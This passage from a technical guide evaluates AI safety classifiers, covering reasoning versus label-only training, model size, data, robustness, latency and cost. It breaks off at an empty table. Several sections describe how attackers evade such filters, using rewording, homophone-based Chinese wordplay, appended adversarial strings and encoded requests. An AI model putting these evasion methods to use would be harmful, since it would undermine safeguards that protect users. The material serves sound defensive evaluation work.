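Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help. A single linear direction in LeanGuard's internal signals separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.926, and LeanGuard matches the 1B GuardReasoner when it reads only the first 512 tokens. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules, or with decisions that require looking something up. The experiment covers models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, not large general-purpose models that reason at length.

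### Why GuardReasoner found a large gain

Liu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion on the same base model and nearly the same data. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write out the reasoning, producing about 460,000 steps. They fine-tuned Llama models on this reasoning and then, much like DT-Guard, added a round of preference training on hard examples.

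For the 1B model, the two papers agree closely on reasoning and differ on the baseline:

| Experiment | Labels only | Fine-tuned with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 74.71 | 81.01 |
| LeanGuard | 81.42 | 81.35 |

So most of the 6.3-point gain in the first row comes from a weak baseline. Other results also suggest the baseline is weak, since a larger model and more data shouldn't make a sound baseline this much worse. Liu and colleagues' label-only score falls as the model grows, from 74.71 at 1B to 72.74 at 3B and 67.48 at 8B. At 8B, the baseline trained on all the source datasets has an F1 of 56.6 on refusals, while one trained on WildGuard's data alone has 87.7. The added datasets may label refusals differently, or not at all.

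The preference training added another 0.7 to 1.0 points. Na's comparison did not include this step, so a team that has already decided to use reasoning might still gain a little by adding it.

GuardReasoner also contains a useful comparison of data and size. The paper lists F1 on prompts for four amounts of training data and describes the result as an effect of quantity. But each of the smaller amounts equals the full dataset minus exactly one of its four sources:

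| Training data | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 78.57 | 80.00 | 80.35 |
| Without ToxicChat (2,801 examples) | 78.22 | 79.48 | 80.13 |
| Without Aegis (10,798) | 78.51 | 79.16 | 80.21 |
| Without BeaverTails (27,186) | 76.09 | 77.70 | 77.83 |

Removing BeaverTails from the training data lowers scores by about 2.5 points at every model size, while going from 1B to 8B raises them by only 1.8, so the 1B model trained on all the data scores higher than the 8B model trained without BeaverTails. All of these models write out their reasoning, so a team that chooses written reasoning still needs good training data.

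### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

Na suggests that the model chooses a verdict before writing a justification for it. Two tests support this. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the decoder's internal signals just before the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

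Neither test is conclusive. Reasoning that reliably reached the right answer would also give the same verdict each time. The average score can stay flat while scores rise on some inputs and fall on others. A more direct test is to compare each verdict with the one the model gives without reasoning.

*Reasoning's Razor* compares an 8B Llama's verdicts with and without reasoning. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those but wrongly flagged 63 others that it had previously let through. So reasoning can change many verdicts, at least in some models. LeanGuard's result suggests that a model trained well on labels makes fewer mistakes of this kind for reasoning to correct.

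### Reasoning and recall at a 1% false-positive rate

At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning model catches 10.1%. The two models differ in both architecture and reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

*Reasoning's Razor* isolates the effect of written reasoning. The researchers, mostly at Apple, fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 on GuardReasoner's data and ran it both with written reasoning before the verdict and with the verdict alone. In both modes, the score was the probability of the "unsafe" token.

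| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Written reasoning raises accuracy but cuts recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) by about two thirds. The accuracy gain may be inflated, because the model had learned from examples with reasoning and had little practice at answering directly. That lack of practice makes the higher recall of direct answers at low FPRs more striking.

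Writing a justification pushes the score towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, the model gave a safe input a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning mode flags about 153 of every 1,000 safe inputs. To reduce that to 10, the threshold has to rise above the scores of nearly all those mistakes, many of which are close to 1. Most unsafe inputs have scores in the same narrow range, so the higher threshold misses them too. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

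Fine-tuning on reasoning traces seems to make the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama's recall at 1% FPR was 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Fine-tuning raised recall without reasoning but cut recall with reasoning by more than half.

Asking the 32-billion-parameter QwQ to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering without reasoning still did better overall. Averaging the scores from answering with and without reasoning worked well for detecting answers that contradict their sources. On safety benchmarks, though, averaging barely changed recall at 1% FPR for three of the four models with at least 7 billion parameters, and lowered it for the fourth from 36.1% to 33.0%. Since averaging also requires running the model both ways, a safety classifier has little to gain from it.

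A team that uses reasoning should take its scores from the verdict token, not from a confidence level the model writes out. For QwQ with reasoning, written confidence gave zero recall at 1% FPR on four of nine datasets.

### Safety Through Reasoning: new policies and fewer examples

The best case for written reasoning is for policies that the classifier hasn't seen. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's training data with and without reasoning traces from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They removed traces that were repetitive or mentioned the correct label. They also trained a dual-mode version in which half of the examples included reasoning and a tag in the input selected the mode.

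They then tested the models on ordinary safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers subjects such as tax and financial advice. CoSA has policies that can contradict the training data, such as one for a game in which violence is allowed. The scores are F1:

| Training | Reasons before verdict | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 83.2 | 84.5 |
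| Reasoning | Yes | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | Yes | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One-sentence reasoning | Yes | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Dual-mode | No | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode | Yes | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Reasoning adds 0.9 points on ordinary benchmarks, about the size of gain that LeanGuard's experiment could have missed. The two studies therefore hardly disagree about fixed policies. The dual-mode model does just as well on these benchmarks without writing out its reasoning, which fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn from reasoning and then classify without it.

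On custom policies, however, reasoning adds 3.3 points, and Na didn't test anything like these policies. Nearly all of the gain comes from CoSA, where F1 rises from 81.8 to 88.2, compared with 87.1 to 87.6 on DynaGuardrail. This makes sense, because a model has to work out what an unfamiliar rule implies when the rule conflicts with its training. But CoSA scores are noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 points across repeated runs of the same reasoning model.

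The benefit of reasoning may also depend on model size. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, reasoning raised the score on custom policies only from 83.1 to 83.4. The CoSA score rose by 1.9 points, but the DynaGuardrail score fell by 1.4, and F1 on DynaGuardrail's tax policy dropped from 87.4 to 74.5. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. Still, these results provide little evidence that reasoning helps a classifier of 4 billion parameters or fewer with new policies.

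Better-targeted data helped that model more. Adding 1,080 conversations, each with instructions about allowed topics, raised the 4B reasoning model's custom-policy score from 83.4 to 84.5. For the 8B model with 5,000 safety examples, the same addition raised the score from 87.1 to 89.3.

Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models need fewer examples, since 5,000 worked as well as the full dataset. But they never trained a label-only model on 5,000 examples, so reasoning might not be why 5,000 were enough. LeanGuard, which uses no reasoning, still reached 81.43 when Na cut its training data to a quarter. With 500 examples, the reasoning model scored 82.8 on safety benchmarks after 50 passes over the data, but averaged 74.6 with the usual training, below the 77.4 of the untrained Llama.

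Full reasoning traces averaged about 300 tokens and increased the time per example by 171%, while one-sentence traces averaged about 15 tokens and increased it by 35%. The one-sentence traces perform as well as full traces on a fixed policy, but they provide much less of the improvement on custom policies.

### GLiGuard: an encoder that reads its labels

An ordinary encoder has one output for each label, so adding a category means changing the classification head and retraining. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the labels into the input instead. Its 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, built at Fastino Labs, takes a list of tasks and labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to judge. The vector at each marker picks up information from both the label and the text, and a small network turns that vector into a score. One pass can therefore judge safety,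 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies together.

| Classifier | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 |

The comparison between GLiGuard and WildGuard is the most informative because both were trained on WildGuard's data. WildGuard is a decoder 23 times larger than GLiGuard, but it has almost no advantage on these averages. However, GLiGuard was also trained on category labels written by GPT-4.1, and the two have different base models.

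This comparison comes from the vendor, and it has several weaknesses. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's outputs based on its average score on these same benchmarks, and that choice added 0.7 points on prompts. They describe all scores as macro F1, but nearly all of WildGuard's match the F1 for the harmful class alone in GuardReasoner's tables, so their table may mix two measures. The result for responses depends on one test, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scores 84.5 and no other model scores above 70.5. Without that test, GLiGuard averages 82.1 and WildGuard 88.5.

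GLiGuard's errors resemble those that hard negatives are meant to fix. It flagged "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" and missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. On XSTest, which checks for false alarms on harmless content that looks harmful, it scored 74.3, while WildGuard scored 94.7. Better training examples might correct many of these errors without a larger model.

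The speed test shows how much the output format matters. Zaratiana and colleagues ran one request at a time on an A100 graphics card:

| Classifier | Output | 64-token input | 1,024-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | Scores | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma 27B | One token | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Structured text | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Structured text | 426 ms | 486 ms |

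A 27B decoder that outputs one token is five times as fast on short inputs as a 4B decoder that writes a few fields. Much of GLiGuard's advertised 16-fold speed advantage over decoders therefore comes from the output format, and GLiGuard is only about three times as fast as ShieldGemma. The decoders also ran on a general-purpose library rather than software built for fast serving.

In their model announcement, *GLiGuard*, Newhauser and Zaratiana acknowledge that decoders can adapt to new policies without changes to their architecture. The GLiGuard model accepts different combinations of the labels it was trained on, but the paper leaves tests of other label sets to future work. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a related design that encodes labels separately and stores the results, which would suit a product with many policies or frequent updates.

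### Choosing by task

If the labels are fixed, a team should start with a recent encoder trained only on labels. It should compare this with a decoder of similar size that outputs a single verdict token, with both thresholds set to match the product's own false positive rate. The team should test long inputs separately. LeanGuard's 512-token window was enough for public benchmarks, but the harmful step in an AI agent's log may come thousands of tokens later.

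If policies change often or differ between customers, a decoder that takes the policy as input is the safer choice. Reasoning is worth testing here, on policies left out of training and at the model size the team plans to deploy. A dual-mode model makes the test easier, because the team can switch reasoning on for new policies and leave it off for familiar ones. If reasoning helps an 8B model but not a 4B one, the team has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra compute for both a larger model and reasoning.

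If people need explanations, the classifier can still give its verdict first. Na suggests generating a rationale only when someone asks for one, such as a reviewer or a user who appeals. Researchers are also trying to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on written rationales and then compresses them into internal steps, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes LR-Guard, a model that can rebuild a written trace on demand. An explanation written after the verdict may not describe what produced the verdict, so a reviewer should check the explanation against the policy and the original text.

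## When a larger model is worth it

A larger classifier costs more on every request, so a team needs to know which tasks it does better and by how much. The most useful evidence comes from model families that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe, although the developer may have tuned one size more carefully than another.

### Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma

Liu and colleagues at Ant Group tested all three sizes of Qwen3Guard as rivals to DT-Guard and reported these average F1 scores:

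| Benchmarks | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for prompts | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| 7 for responses | 85.8 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Mean of the two averages | 84.2 | 84.8 | 85.8 |

The gain from 0.6B to 8B is small partly because some of the benchmarks are too easy to reveal a difference. The smallest model already scores about 99% on SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. More than half of the gain on prompts comes from two benchmarks. F1 rises from 71.1% to 79.7% on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and from 85.3% to 90.8% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful. A team whose traffic includes many such cases can expect to gain more than 1.6 points. The same increase in size added 10 points on the production traffic that Prem used to test MiniGuard.

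Results are much less consistent for ShieldGemma, which Google released in 2024 in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the TRACE benchmark of Wu and colleagues, the 9B version has an F1 of 60.5% on prompts and the 2B version 49.4%. In Young's test of ten classifiers, the 2B version did better. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two larger versions on nine Chinese datasets, and the 9B version averaged 51.2% and the 27B version 47.2%.

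I wouldn't draw any conclusion about size from these numbers. Flagging every prompt in TRACE would give an F1 of 72.6%, higher than either ShieldGemma model's. Wu and colleagues also report that ShieldGemma's recall is higher than its precision. With an F1 of 49.4%, that would mean the 2B model flags a larger share of safe prompts than of unsafe ones, so something probably went wrong in the set-up. ShieldGemma also covers only four kinds of harm at every size.

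### The benchmark that found no correlation with size

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 classifiers with 0.11 to 20 billion parameters on 79,331 texts. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size was 0.21 (p = 0.48), and they concluded that larger models aren't safer.

Fourteen classifiers are too few to support that. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong benefit from size. The result also depends heavily on two models. Removing the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard raises the correlation in the published table to about 0.43, and also removing the 12B Llama Guard 4 raises it to about 0.64.

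Those two models have low recall partly because they flag very little. The false-positive rates here follow from the published recall, precision and class balance:

| Classifier | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7% |

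Harsh and colleagues ranked Qwen3Guard first using the setting in the top row, which flags nearly half of all safe texts. With the other setting, it would have ranked tenth. When both models have an FPR of 7%, the 4B model still catches almost twice as much as the 20B model, so it does lead on this test, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

The labels are another problem. All of the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, where an automatic scorer had rated each text for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe, so the test largely measures agreement with that scorer. EthicalEye, an encoder with 270 million parameters, catches 92% of the profanity, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 9%. EthicalEye catches only 19% of the violence. Many products have no rule against swearing, so a classifier that doesn't flag it may be following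 its policy.

Better labels and a common FPR still wouldn't show whether size helps, because the 14 classifiers are unrelated. If the developers of the smaller classifiers happened to have better data, the overall correlation between size and performance could be zero even if size helped within every family.

### Judging a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal, so a product that stores or displays traces may need to check them too. For TRACE, Wu and colleagues had four reasoning models, two of them with their refusals removed, respond to each prompt. Three larger models then labelled each prompt, trace and final response by majority vote.

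These are the F1 scores for the three families with the best results:

| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B to 8B | 85.5 to 88.4 | 71.8 to 75.7 | 81.5 to 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B to 8B | 83.5 to 91.2 | 65.9 to 82.6 | 68.7 to 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B to 8B | 88.2 to 88.3 | 76.6 to 84.3 | 81.7 to 86.1 |

Larger models help most on the traces. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard family gains nothing from size on prompts but almost 8 points on traces. The gains don't always come steadily. Qwen3Guard improves by only 0.3 points on traces from 0.6B to 4B, and the rest of its gain comes from 4B to 8B.

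Traces are long, and a model may mention a harmful method while deciding whether to refuse. The classifier has to follow the reasoning to tell a warning from an instruction. Developers have also trained most classifiers on prompts and final responses, not on traces. Nobody in this comparison fine-tuned a small classifier on labelled traces before attributing the gap to size. Training on a few thousand might close much of that gap, as training on agent traces did for UniGuard on one benchmark.

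Wu and colleagues also compare two amounts of training data. The 8B versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard share a base model, Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million training examples and YuFeng-XGuard 2.80 million. Adding the smallest version of each family gives a rough two-by-two grid for reasoning traces:

| | 0.6B | 8B | Size effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 1.19 million examples | 71.8 | 75.7 | +3.9 |
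| YuFeng-XGuard, 2.80 million examples | 76.6 | 84.3 | +7.7 |
| Difference between families | +4.8 | +8.5 | |

On traces, the smallest YuFeng-XGuard slightly outscores the largest Qwen3Guard, and switching from Qwen3Guard to YuFeng-XGuard improves the score more at the larger size than at the smaller one. Better training and a larger model therefore seem to reinforce each other on traces. The pattern reverses on prompts, where a larger model adds 3.0 points for Qwen3Guard and nothing for YuFeng-XGuard.

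Wu and colleagues call the evidence on data quantity only suggestive, because the families also differ in data quality, labelling and fine-tuning. In addition, TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from a dataset called S-Eval, which shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard, so the newer family may have been trained on more prompts of this kind.

### Chinese wordplay and 31 categories of harm

CHILLGuard is the best test of size in this section, because Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters at several stages as they improved the training data. The classifiers check Chinese text against a policy with 31 categories based on Chinese regulations. Writers can try to evade a filter by replacing a banned word with one that sounds the same, alluding to a historical event, or saying the opposite of what they mean. Recognising these tactics takes knowledge of the language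 and culture, which a larger base model is more likely to have learned in pretraining.

The starting set has 405,007 examples, including 109,312 prompts that a language model rewrote in these indirect styles. In the first round, a generator wrote four new versions of each example, and the team trained a new classifier from scratch on the old and new examples. In the second round, they used preference training to push the generator towards rewrites that the classifier got wrong, then trained another classifier from scratch. They tried the preference training with standard DPO and with their own variant, which adjusts the strength of the preference during training.

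| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| One round of rewrites | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| Two rounds, standard DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Two rounds, adjusted DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Going from 1.7B to 4B adds 16.1 points of F1 with the starting set but only 6.7 with the best data, an interaction of −9.4. Better data therefore replaces more than half of the benefit of size. On DynaBench, a larger model gave no benefit with UniGuard's new data. The 1.7B model with the best data also scores higher than the 4B and 8B models with the starting set, so improving the data was the better choice for a team that could make only one of the two changes.

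Going from 4B to 8B adds almost nothing at any stage, so a team that compared only 1.7B with 8B would have chosen a model twice as large as it needed.

The smallest model was also the most sensitive to the training method. It scored 10 points lower with standard DPO than with the adjusted version, while the larger models scored about one point lower. Leaving the indirect rewrites out of the starting set lowered the score by 6.9 points at 1.7B and 4.5 at 8B. A small classifier can come close to a larger one here, but its performance depends more on getting the data and training right. These are single scores, however, and some of the variation could be chance.

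The grid does not cleanly separate the effects of harder data and model size. The rewrites increase both the amount of data and its difficulty, and because the second round targets a classifier's own mistakes, each model size may have received different examples.

The test set also comes from the same pipeline as the training data. On the other eight Chinese datasets, the averages are 73.9% at 1.7B, 76.5% at 4B and about 76.2% at 8B, so the benefit of a larger model is closer to 3 points on text from other sources.

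HaloGuard's false flags in Indic and Southeast Asian languages suggest that a larger model is a poor substitute for training data in those languages. CHILLGuard's larger models did improve, but on a language that the training data already covered well.

### Detecting a hazard and describing it

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for robots. It takes an image of a room and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. It decides whether the action is risky and, if so, describes the hazard. They fine-tuned the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, on the same 15,100 examples.

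They tested the models on 329 real photographs and on 563 synthetic images from the same source as the training data. "Risk" is accuracy on the yes-or-no verdict. "Hazard" is the share of correctly detected risks that the model also described correctly, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Risk, real | Hazard, real | Risk, synthetic | Hazard, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, not fine-tuned | 47.2% | 5.9% | 59.4% | 27.4% |
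| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 47.3% | 10.5% | 58.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, not fine-tuned | 49.5% | 26.7% | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| EMBGuard 2B | 51.6% | 7.4% | 68.3% | 36.6% |
| EMBGuard 4B | 54.3% | 14.6% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

Choi and colleagues describe the small models as competitive with GPT-5.1, but on the real photographs this is true only because every model does badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, 58.4%, but it called 83% of the harmless scenes risky. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the set is roughly balanced between risky and harmless scenes. People reached 85.6% on a sample of the photographs.

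The synthetic images allow a fairer comparison. On these, fine-tuning raised the 2B model's verdict accuracy by 9 points and the 4B model's by 13, enough to match a general model with 235 billion parameters. The 4B model gained only 1.5 points on descriptions. Doubling EMBGuard's size raised its hazard accuracy from 36.6% to 50.1% and its verdict accuracy by 3 points.

Describing a risk takes more knowledge than giving a verdict, because the model has to identify the relevant objects and what they do, then explain how the action would cause harm. A small model can learn from examples that some scenes tend to be risky without being able to explain why. Both sizes had the same training data, so the larger model's better descriptions are partly due to its size. But Choi and colleagues didn't try a larger training set or fine-tune any model above 4B, so we can't tell how much more either would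 help.

A filter that only blocks an action can use a small model, but a robot that has to fix the problem may need a larger one because it relies on the description of the hazard to choose a precaution. In another experiment, the team passed a classifier's output to the model that plans the robot's actions. The planner chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the risk type and the hazard were both right, and 58.6% of the time when the hazard was wrong.

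### Policies supplied at run time

When each customer writes its own policy, the classifier has to apply rules that weren't in its training data. On the test of new policies in *Shieldstral*, the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, compared with 91.3% for the 3B Shieldstral.

Mistral's researchers had already improved the small model's data. They attribute the remaining gap to gpt-oss-safeguard having more parameters, reasoning in writing before it answers, and receiving a separate policy prompt for each category.

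Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the lead of the larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, NVIDIA's 4B Nemotron-3.5-Safety also reasons before answering, but it scored 91.8% in the same test, only 0.5 points above Shieldstral and 2.3 below gpt-oss-safeguard. The three models have different base models and training data, though, so this is weak evidence that size explains the lead.

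TRACE also tests whether a classifier can choose the category of harm from a list in its instructions. Gpt-oss-safeguard leads again, with an F1 of 62.3%. YuFeng-XGuard scores 53.2% at 8B and 52.6% at 0.6B, so a thirteenfold increase in size barely improves the score. PolyGuard also improves with size, but its 8B version reaches only 16.6%. Training on examples that require following supplied categories appears to matter far more than size, so a team should add such examples to its training data before trying a larger model.

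### Adversarial inputs

Attackers reword a request until a classifier lets it through. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger classifiers resist this better. They fine-tuned models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam and choosing the less harmful of two responses. They then ran automated attacks that added a short string to each text to try to change the verdict, and measured the share of correct verdicts that an attack reversed.

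Without any training against attacks, larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, one attack reversed nearly all of the smallest model's classifications but under 20% of the largest Pythia model's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Accuracy on spam without attacks was at least 98% at every size, so a clean test set would not have revealed the weakness.

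Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Adversarial training was more dependable than increasing model size alone, and it worked for small models too.

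Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. The better choice therefore depends on whether the team is short of attacks to train on or computation. If software can generate attacks easily, a small model trained for more rounds is the better choice because it needs less computation. If each attack takes a human expert an afternoon, a larger model makes better use of the few examples available.

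Size also helped when the attack changed. The classifiers were trained on attack strings at the end of a text, then tested on strings inserted slightly earlier. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the beginning, no model did well. A larger model therefore gives some protection against variations on a known attack, but little against a very different one.

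These experiments used general classifiers with a new output layer, and only some of the tasks concern safety. TRACE has a little evidence on real safety classifiers. On requests disguised with simple codes, Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 2.4% at 0.6B to 24.8% at 4B and 43.5% at 8B, probably because the larger models can decode some of them. PolyGuard's F1 stays below 5% at both sizes. Software that decodes such text before classification would take less compute than a larger model, and wouldn't depend on whether the classifier can decode it.

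### Signs that a small model has reached its limit

The clearest sign that a classifier needs a larger model is that the current one can't learn its own training examples. A team can collect the examples the model still gets wrong after training and have people check the labels. If the labels are right and further training doesn't help, it's worth training the next size up on the same data. If the larger model learns those examples and also does better on new ones, the original was probably too small. If the small model gets its training examples right but fails on new text, more varied training examples are the first thing to try.

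Another sign that a model is too small is that every improvement makes something else worse. New examples might fix false flags on medical questions but lower recall on self-harm, even though the self-harm examples are still in the training set. Choi and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they trained the part of their model that reads images. The model got better at detecting risk but worse at explaining hazards, which they attributed to the limited capacity of small models. A bad mix of examples can cause the same problem, so it is worth changing the proportions before changing the model.

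Missing knowledge is easy to test for. If the classifier misses a threat that uses local slang, the team can add the slang's meaning to the input and run the classifier again. If the verdict is now correct, the model can apply the rule and lacked only the meaning. A glossary or some targeted examples will be enough if there are 50 such terms. A larger model makes more sense if new terms appear every week across many languages, although it will also need updating.

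The team can do a similar check when a classifier misses a harmful step in a long agent log, by running the classifier on only the relevant passage. If it classifies the passage correctly, the length of the log is the problem, and splitting the log into overlapping sections may solve it. Splitting won't work if the harm appears only when steps far apart are read together, and such cases are a better reason to pay for a larger model.

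Before switching to a larger model, the team should train both sizes on its improved data and compare their recall at the false-positive rate it can accept. It should move up one size at a time.

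## Calculating cost and speed in deployment

An 8-billion-parameter classifier has 13 times as many weights as a 0.6-billion-parameter one but rarely costs 13 times as much to run. It may cost three times as much, or no more if either model would leave the same graphics card mostly idle. The difference depends on memory, input length, the number of generated tokens and traffic.

### Memory

The memory for a model's weights follows from its size and numerical precision:

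bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A decoder also caches two vectors per layer for every token and reuses them when processing later tokens. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6B model has 28 layers and the 8B model has 36, and both store vectors of 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 0.11 MB per token for the small model and 0.15 MB for the large one.

| | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
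| Weights, 16-bit | 1.2 GB | 16 GB |
| Weights, 8-bit | 0.6 GB | 8 GB |
| Weights, 4-bit | 0.3 GB | 4 GB |
| Cache for 64 requests of 1,000 tokens | 7.3 GB | 9.4 GB |

With 64 requests in progress, the small model needs 8.5 GB at 16-bit precision and the large one needs 25.4 GB. The large model needs only about three times as much memory because its cache is barely larger than the small model's. A team that classifies long agent logs may therefore save less memory with the small model than the parameter counts suggest.

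### Latency

A model performs about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. It can process all the input tokens together, but it generates output tokens one at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each one. A rough estimate for a single request is

time = overhead + 2Nn / F + T × W / B

where n is the number of input tokens, T the number of tokens generated after the first, W the size of the weights in bytes, F the operations the hardware performs per second and B the bytes it reads per second.

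Take a 500-token input and 16-bit weights, and assume 200 trillion operations and 2 trillion bytes per second, roughly what a data-centre graphics card can manage:

| | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | 3 ms | 40 ms |
| Generating 20 more tokens | 12 ms | 160 ms |
| Total before overhead | 15 ms | 200 ms |

If the verdict is a single token, the second row no longer applies, and the 8B model takes 40 ms. Shortening the output can therefore save more time than switching to a model half the size.

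Waiting time grows quickly as a server gets busier. If requests arrive at random and the server handles them one by one, the average response time is about s / (1 − u), where s is the time to process one request and u is the share of time the server is busy. At four requests a second, the 8B model in this example is busy 80% of the time and responds in one second on average, while the 0.6B model is busy 6% of the time and responds in 16 ms. Real servers reduce these delays by processing requests in batches, so that one read of the weights serves many requests.

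Some models separate memory from speed. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token, so its total size determines the memory and its active size most of the computation. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber chose such a model to keep its customer-facing agents within their intended tasks. They wanted a response in under 100 ms:

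| Model | Median latency | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B, 8-bit | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B, 3B active, 8-bit | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |

The 30B model is faster than the 8B one, though its weights need about 30 GB. It also misses twice as many attacks, so part of its advantage on legitimate requests may come from flagging fewer requests overall. Uber gave each model a written policy, and the comparison includes no 3B model fine-tuned on Uber's own examples. Pal and colleagues separately tested a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on agents outside its training data.

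### Measured speed and cost

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, shows that size can have little effect on latency when a model generates no text. Its classifiers detect attacks on AI agents and come in four sizes. In the fast mode, small classification heads read the model's internal signals after one pass over the input. On one A100 graphics card, with one request at a time, the 0.8B model takes 45 ms and the 9B model takes 57 ms, so most of that time must be overhead that both models share. When the same models write out their reasoning, they take 3.6 to 7.2 seconds.

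The larger model takes 12 milliseconds longer and raises F1 in the fast mode from 88.2% to 91.2% on a test adapted from other teams' datasets. The published precision and recall imply that the smaller model wrongly flags about 47% of the safe requests in that test and the larger one about 37%. Both models need a higher threshold or better training examples before a team considers the difference in speed.

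Latency for a single request is a poor guide to cost, though, because a server can process many requests together. If it handles them one at a time, a million requests cost

hourly price × milliseconds per request / 3.6

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a support vector machine, a simple model that works from word frequencies, costs $0.17 per million requests on an ordinary processor, while a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma costs $13.54 on a graphics card. These prices are probably too low, because Majhi and colleagues timed the models on more powerful machines than the ones whose rental prices they used.

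Prem gives costs under load for MiniGuard, its 0.6B classifier, and NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron classifier:

| | MiniGuard 0.6B | Nemotron 8B |
|---|---|---|
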